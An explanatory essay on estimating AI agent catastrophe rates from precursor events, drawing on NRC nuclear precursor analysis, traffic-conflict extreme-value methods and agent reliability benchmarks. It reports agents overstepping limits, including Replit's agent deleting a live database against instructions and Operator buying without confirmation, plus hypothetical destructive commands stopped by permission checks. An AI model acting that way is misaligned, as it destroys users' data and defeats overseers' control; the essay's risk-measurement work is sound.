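An agent that has never caused a catastrophe may still have issued thousands of dangerous commands that a safeguard stopped. Engineers call such an event a precursor: a less severe event that could have become a catastrophe had further safeguards failed. Precursors are often common enough to count, and they lead to an estimate of the catastrophe rate:

catastrophe rate = precursor rate × probability that the remaining safeguards fail.

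If there are several kinds of precursor, the analyst does this for each kind and adds the results. The method replaces one number that is too small to measure with two that may be measurable, but it covers only catastrophes that begin with a precursor someone has thought of.

### Precursors in nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pioneered this kind of analysis. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that a review group recommended it in 1978. The NRC set up its accident sequence precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The catastrophe here is severe damage to a reactor's core.

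The programme uses event trees. A tree starts with an initiating event, such as the loss of the main pumps that supply water to cool the reactor. It then splits at each safeguard into one branch for success and one for failure, until every path ends safely or in core damage. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it.

Suppose a reactor loses its main pumps. The emergency pumps fail one time in 1,000 when needed, and if they fail, operators fail to cool the core by other means one time in 20. The event's conditional core-damage probability is then 1/1,000 × 1/20, or 5 in 100,000. If the emergency pumps had also failed during the event, the analyst would set their failure probability to 1, and the result would be 1 in 20. The operators' success on that occasion doesn't reduce the figure, because they might not succeed the next time.

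The same tree can assess a fault even if no emergency occurred while the fault was present. Suppose a test reveals that the emergency pumps have been broken for three months. If the main pumps fail once every five years on average, the chance of losing them during those three months was about 5%. The tree gives a 1/20 chance of core damage when both sets of pumps are out, so the fault added about 5% × 1/20, or 0.25 percentage points, to the probability of core damage.

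The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the usual threshold for a precursor at a one in a million probability of core damage, and the threshold for a significant precursor at one in 1,000. The highest probability it lists from 1973 onwards is 0.4, for a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables, and one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling.

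### Do the nuclear estimates agree with experience?

If the conditional probabilities are right, their sum over many events should be close to the number of accidents. The table shows the sum of the values that NRC gives for significant precursors.

| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of probabilities | Core-damage accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1973 to March 1979 | 28 | 0.91 | 1 |
| After Three Mile Island, to 2024 | 21 | 0.11 | 0 |

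The one accident is Three Mile Island, which is not among the 28 precursors. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because analysts assigned the early probabilities after the accident and two events account for 77% of the first sum.

A fairer test is to compare an estimate with what happened afterwards. According to Sattison, analysts used the precursors of 1969 to 1979 to estimate a rate of 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. Their estimate for 1980 and 1981 fell to 0.16, which they attributed to more reliable systems, added protection and weaker links between failures. US plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without core damage. The expected number of accidents in that time is about nine at the higher rate and 0.6 at the lower rate, which gives about a 53% chance of none.

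The later record is therefore consistent with the lower estimate, but also with a much lower one. By the rule of three, 4,000 accident-free reactor-years alone can only show that the rate is below about 0.75 per 1,000 reactor-years. Two years of precursor data had already given an estimate nearly five times lower than that limit.

### Estimating crashes from close encounters

Road-safety researchers estimate the number of crashes from traffic conflicts, in which two road users nearly collide. A simple method multiplies the number of conflicts by a fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts. An extreme-value estimate instead uses how close each encounter came to a crash.

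One measure of closeness is the time between one car leaving a spot and another car reaching it. A gap of zero is a crash. Suppose researchers film a junction and record every gap shorter than one second. Let y be the amount by which a gap falls short of one second. Extreme-value theory suggests that, for sufficiently close encounters,

P(y > d) = (1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−d/σ). The researchers estimate both parameters from near misses, then set d to one second to get the probability of a crash.

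If the junction has 60 such encounters a day and σ is 0.1 seconds, the forecast depends heavily on ξ.

| Shape ξ | Chance that an encounter is a crash | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1 in 1 million | one every 48 years |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | one a year |
| 0.05 | 1 in 3,300 | 6.6 a year |

In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006), Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko compared such estimates with crash records for signalised junctions and found a promising relationship. This supports using the method to identify the more dangerous junctions, but it is weaker support for the predicted number of crashes, since estimates that were all ten times too high would rank the junctions equally well.

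### Why a fixed ratio misleads

The best-known fixed ratio comes from Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance investigator, who wrote in 1931 that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Critics usually object that minor and major accidents often have different causes. Cleaning up a factory's wet floors will reduce sprained ankles, for example, but won't make its boiler less likely to explode.

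The ratio of lesser failures to serious ones can be very different for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the comparison with Waymo's record, human drivers would have had about 18 injury crashes for every serious one, while Waymo had about 60 for every serious one. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 182 injury crashes would predict ten serious crashes, but Waymo had about three.

Precursors also differ greatly in how close they come to an accident. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors in ten years. Two of them, which both began with a loss of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. Preventing half of the other 72 would nearly halve the count but cut the risk by less than a fifth.

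Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 mistaken deletions by an agent come from confusion over temporary folders and can't harm anything important. The other ten come from using the wrong login, and one of those ten destroys a customer's database. If the developer fixes the folder problem, mistaken deletions fall by 99%. A developer who assumed a fixed ratio of lost databases to mistaken deletions would predict 99% fewer lost databases, but the true number wouldn't change. The developer can avoid this error by estimating the probability of catastrophe separately for each cause.

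### A destructive command in three steps

Suppose the hypothetical agent mistakenly issues 20 destructive commands a day. A permission check blocks most of them, and a backup usually repairs the damage from the rest. The catastrophe in this example is the permanent loss of a customer's data. After a month, the developer has these figures.

| Quantity | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive commands issued in error | 600 in 30 days | 20 a day |
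| Share not blocked | 12 of 600 | 2% |
| Share without a usable backup | 3 of 300 trial restorations | 1% |

Multiplying the estimates gives 20 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.004 catastrophes a day, or one every 250 days. The three failed restorations are the weakest part of the evidence. The 95% interval, allowing for chance variation in all three counts, is roughly 70 to 900 days.

That range is wide, but a month without a catastrophe would by itself show only that the average wait is at least ten days. The developer can also tell that another 3,000 trial restorations would narrow the range far more than another month of counting commands.

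### When one cause defeats two safeguards

The multiplication assumes that a command that gets past the permission check is no more likely than any other to lack a usable backup. Suppose instead that one in 20 of the unblocked commands comes from an administrator's account, which the check exempts and which can also delete the backups. The probability of having no usable backup after an unblocked command is then

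0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595,

compared with 0.01 in the trials. The agent causes a catastrophe every 42 days on average instead of every 250.

Making ordinary backup failures ten times rarer would raise the true average time to a catastrophe only from 42 days to 49, although a calculation that assumes the failures are independent would give 2,500 days. Taking away the administrator account's power to delete backups would raise the average to the original estimate of 250 days, even with the existing backups.

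Testers can't find the problem through trial restorations if they choose the backups at random. The developer needs to check what happened to the backup after each command that got through. Even then, with 12 such commands a month, 54% of months would include none from the administrator's account, so it is better to examine directly what each account can do.

The NRC's list includes several real cases. At Kewaunee in 1975, resin beads leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers of all the emergency feedwater pumps, including a pump with a different power source. At Salem in 1983, the same mechanical fault kept both automatic shutdown breakers from opening, and it happened again three days later. Operators shut the reactor down by hand.

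### Severity scores for agents

Researchers have begun to measure lesser failures of AI agents systematically. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures of how consistent, robust, predictable and safe an agent is. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tests used the 165 general-assistant tasks in GAIA, such as finding facts on the web, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times.

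Two of the measures concern safety. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of a set of rules, such as checking a customer's identity or refunding the right amount. Harm severity uses only the tasks with a violation. A language model grades the worst error in each, and the grade becomes a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high. The score is 1 minus the average weight. The two combine into

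risk = share of tasks with a violation × average weight of those violations.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Safety improved more, and recent leading models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations in the airline tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. On the project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, ten of the 15 agents have harm scores of 0.50 or less, which means their violations were of at least medium severity on average. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that every violation was of medium severity, or that a third were high and the rest low, and the difference matters when assessing the risk of catastrophe.

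The combined score has a similar weakness because it gives the same risk, 0.01, to an agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and to one with high-severity violations in 1%. The severity scale also stops at 1, so losing one file permanently could count as much as losing every customer's data. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide rare, severe harm.

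If a developer recorded the size of each harm, an analyst could extrapolate to larger ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payment errors a year above $1,000, and the share of them above x dollars is (1,000/x)^a. Errors above $1 million happen once a year if a is 1, but once every 32 years if a is 1.5. With only 20 errors on record, the developer could hardly tell these values apart. A thousand errors would be enough, but the forecast would still fail if the largest errors had a different cause. As Pan and colleagues point out, most failures of agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so an analyst can learn little about the largest harms from the average.

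The scores can't yet serve as precursor rates, partly because they don't show how many further safeguards stood between a violation and a catastrophe. The best compliance score on the tracker is 0.99, which would mean violations in about 10,000 of the hypothetical agent's daily tasks. The grading instructions also exclude blocked attempts, which a precursor analysis would need. For GAIA, the grader must not count dangerous code that a sandbox blocked, and for the airline tasks it counts a destructive action only if the agent carried it out.

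Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given early warning of known incidents, such as when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and when OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Their claim is plausible, but they matched the measures to incidents that had already happened. A stronger test would score agents before release and then check whether those with worse scores caused more harm in use.

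### What incident lists can and cannot show

Public records of agent incidents grew during 2025 and 2026. They include disclosures from the summer of 2026 by developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Pan and colleagues note that these incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, some with the usual safeguards reduced or switched off. Researchers have started an Agent Incident Registry, which links each case to its sources.

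Records of near misses and lesser failures are useful for building event trees because they show paths to harm that a developer may not have considered. They rarely include exposure, so they can't supply the probabilities for those trees.

Without data on exposure, even the direction of a trend can be wrong. If a list contains 10 destroyed databases one year and 40 the next, but agents did ten times as much work in the second year, the reported rate per task fell by 60%. The true rate could still have risen if people reported a smaller share of incidents in the second year.

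Under-reporting also distorts the second factor in the precursor formula, because people are more likely to report a disaster than a narrow escape. Suppose agents issue 1,010 destructive commands, of which ten cause permanent losses. If victims report 80% of the losses but users report only 1% of the narrow escapes, the list will contain eight losses and ten escapes. An analyst would conclude that 44% of destructive commands end in permanent loss, when the true figure is 1%. If the analyst multiplied that 44% by a command rate from a developer's complete logs, the forecast would be 45 times too high. An estimate of the command rate from the list alone would be 56 times too low.

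Nuclear regulators largely avoid this problem. The law requires US plants to report certain faults in a standard format, and inspectors work permanently at every site. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". For the first study, analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports and found 169 precursors. The system still has gaps. One of the ten precursors that the NRC identified for 2024 came from an inspection, and the plant had issued no event report.

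No comparable public record exists for AI agents. Developers are better placed than outsiders to build one, since their systems can count tasks and record blocked commands that customers would not notice. For each dangerous command, they would need to record its cause, which safeguards it got past, which ones remained and whether those were working. Bouke's audit found no published evaluation with complete records of how runs end, and deployment logs are usually private.
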